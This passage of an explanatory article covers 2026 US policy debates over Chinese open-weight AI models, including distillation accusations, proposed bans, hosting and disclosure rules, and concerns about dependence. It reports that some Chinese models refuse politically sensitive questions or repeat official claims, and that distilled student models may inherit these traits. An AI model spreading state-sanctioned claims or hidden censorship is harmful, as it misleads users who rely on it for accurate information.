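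The agency also relies on DeepSeek's description of its own rules, which mentions avoiding sensitive information and anything that could endanger national or international security. The agency concludes from this that "virtually any field can be censored". This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible list of rules without having been trained on them, and many American models would describe themselves in similar terms.

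### The debate over restrictions in 2026

The US Commerce Department drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, well before Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which cites Axios. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules.

K3's release in July 2026 strengthened the supporters of restrictions. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy head Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. According to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, some AI experts doubt the accusation. In this dispute, "distillation" means Chinese companies training their models on American models' answers. Officials treat it as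 theft of intellectual property, which is a separate issue from what an American student model might inherit from a Chinese teacher model.

Officials then discussed much harsher measures, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which is based on New York Times reporting. Axios reported another option, an executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies that host Chinese models.

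Rules on hosting would affect distillation more than a ban on downloads would. Many developers lack the hardware to run the largest Chinese models and would have to collect the models' answers through a cloud provider. If American providers stopped hosting these models, developers could turn to the Chinese companies' own services, where filters outside the model may add refusals to the training data.

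Several companies lobbying on the issue had money at stake. According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pushed for restrictions on their cheaper Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and cyber defense. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models while reportedly lobbying in private to restrict Chinese ones. At the time, the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general ban.

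In August the administration retreated. At an August 4 meeting, officials told the leading American AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing under a new safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary program for companies to submit advanced models for review. CAISI should still be able to test Chinese models, since it can download the weights without the developer's help. Later that month, after the protests from Silicon Valley, the administration set aside the harsher options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

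Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. Zhou describes the American response as a mixture of technical defenses, bans on government purchases and support for domestic models. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed federal regulations, so any purchasing bans in force at the time had gaps.

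New rules that followed on November 16 restrict China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). They are meant to limit how Chinese companies train models and do not affect Americans who use those models.

On November 20, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and Kratsios's office had discussed the most recent proposal, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The requirement would discourage use of the models without banning them. Until then, officials had taken no restrictive or punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Moolenaar welcomed the proposal. He and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had already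 opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

A disclosure rule would have to define what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb's agent clearly would count, and Cursor's Composer 2 probably should, because it contains Kimi's retrained weights. A Llama model trained on Qwen's answers contains no Chinese weights, so its developer might have nothing to disclose, even though the model could repeat Chinese official claims. A rule that covered such models would be hard to enforce, because identifying a model's undisclosed teacher from its answers is still unreliable outside controlled experiments.

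Uncertainty may discourage companies from using untrusted open-weight models even without a rule against them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials could "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Gorlla, CTGT's founder, told Semafor that people in regulated industries were already "stuck in paralysis" over whether to approve such models.

### Gradual influence, dependence and raw material

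Gorlla also thinks officials worry most about millions of Americans slowly absorbing Beijing's view of the world, and less about a single unanswered question on Tiananmen. Remler argues similarly that widespread adoption embeds party ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". According to Remler, Chinese military commentators raised a similar concern in 2023, warning that Western systems could subtly influence their users' behavior.

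This concern is hard to test. CAISI's scores show that a DeepSeek model repeats somewhat more official claims in English than American models do, but they don't measure whether readers believe those claims. A difference of 2 or 3 points on questions chosen for political sensitivity would rarely matter to an individual user. It could matter if a large share of the public relied on the same few models and if models distilled from them repeated the same claims under other names.

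The argument about dependence on Chinese models would hold even if the models had no censorship or hidden behaviors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives Rakuten AI 3.0 as one example. The model received money from Japan's national AI program, and its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The article also describes a new intergovernmental organization, founded by 29 countries in Shanghai in July 2026, that will spread Chinese AI abroad. It warns that an institution with the power to distribute a resource can also ration it.

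Opponents of restrictions see downloaded models as material that the buyer can inspect and change. "These are raw materials. It's software," Jane Horvath, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, told Semafor. She questions whether a ban makes sense given CTGT's result. Semafor's technology columnist says trying to enforce a ban on downloadable models would be futile. He says anyone can strip out the propaganda Beijing requires, but also the safeguards against misuse. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality, and runs it within its own infrastructure.

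The comparison with raw material is partly fair. Researchers have learned most of what they know about censorship in Chinese models because they could download the weights, and a government ban on those models would make this research harder. But CTGT's experiment used only a few finance hints, so it is a weak basis for policy on distillation in general. Perplexity had the skill and the motive to remove R1's censorship, yet it still served users a compressed version that refused questions about Tiananmen. A small company that downloads Qwen to answer customers' emails is unlikely to check the model as closely.

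China itself may reduce the supply of these models. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that the draft could also restrict overseas use of language models considered "world-leading". Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. These developments support the argument about dependence, since a company that plans its products around free Chinese models may not get the next one. Copies already downloaded would keep working, as would any student models trained from them.

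If the best Chinese teacher models are available only as online services, neither developers nor CAISI will be able to test the weights on their own machines, so distillers would not necessarily be safer from censorship.
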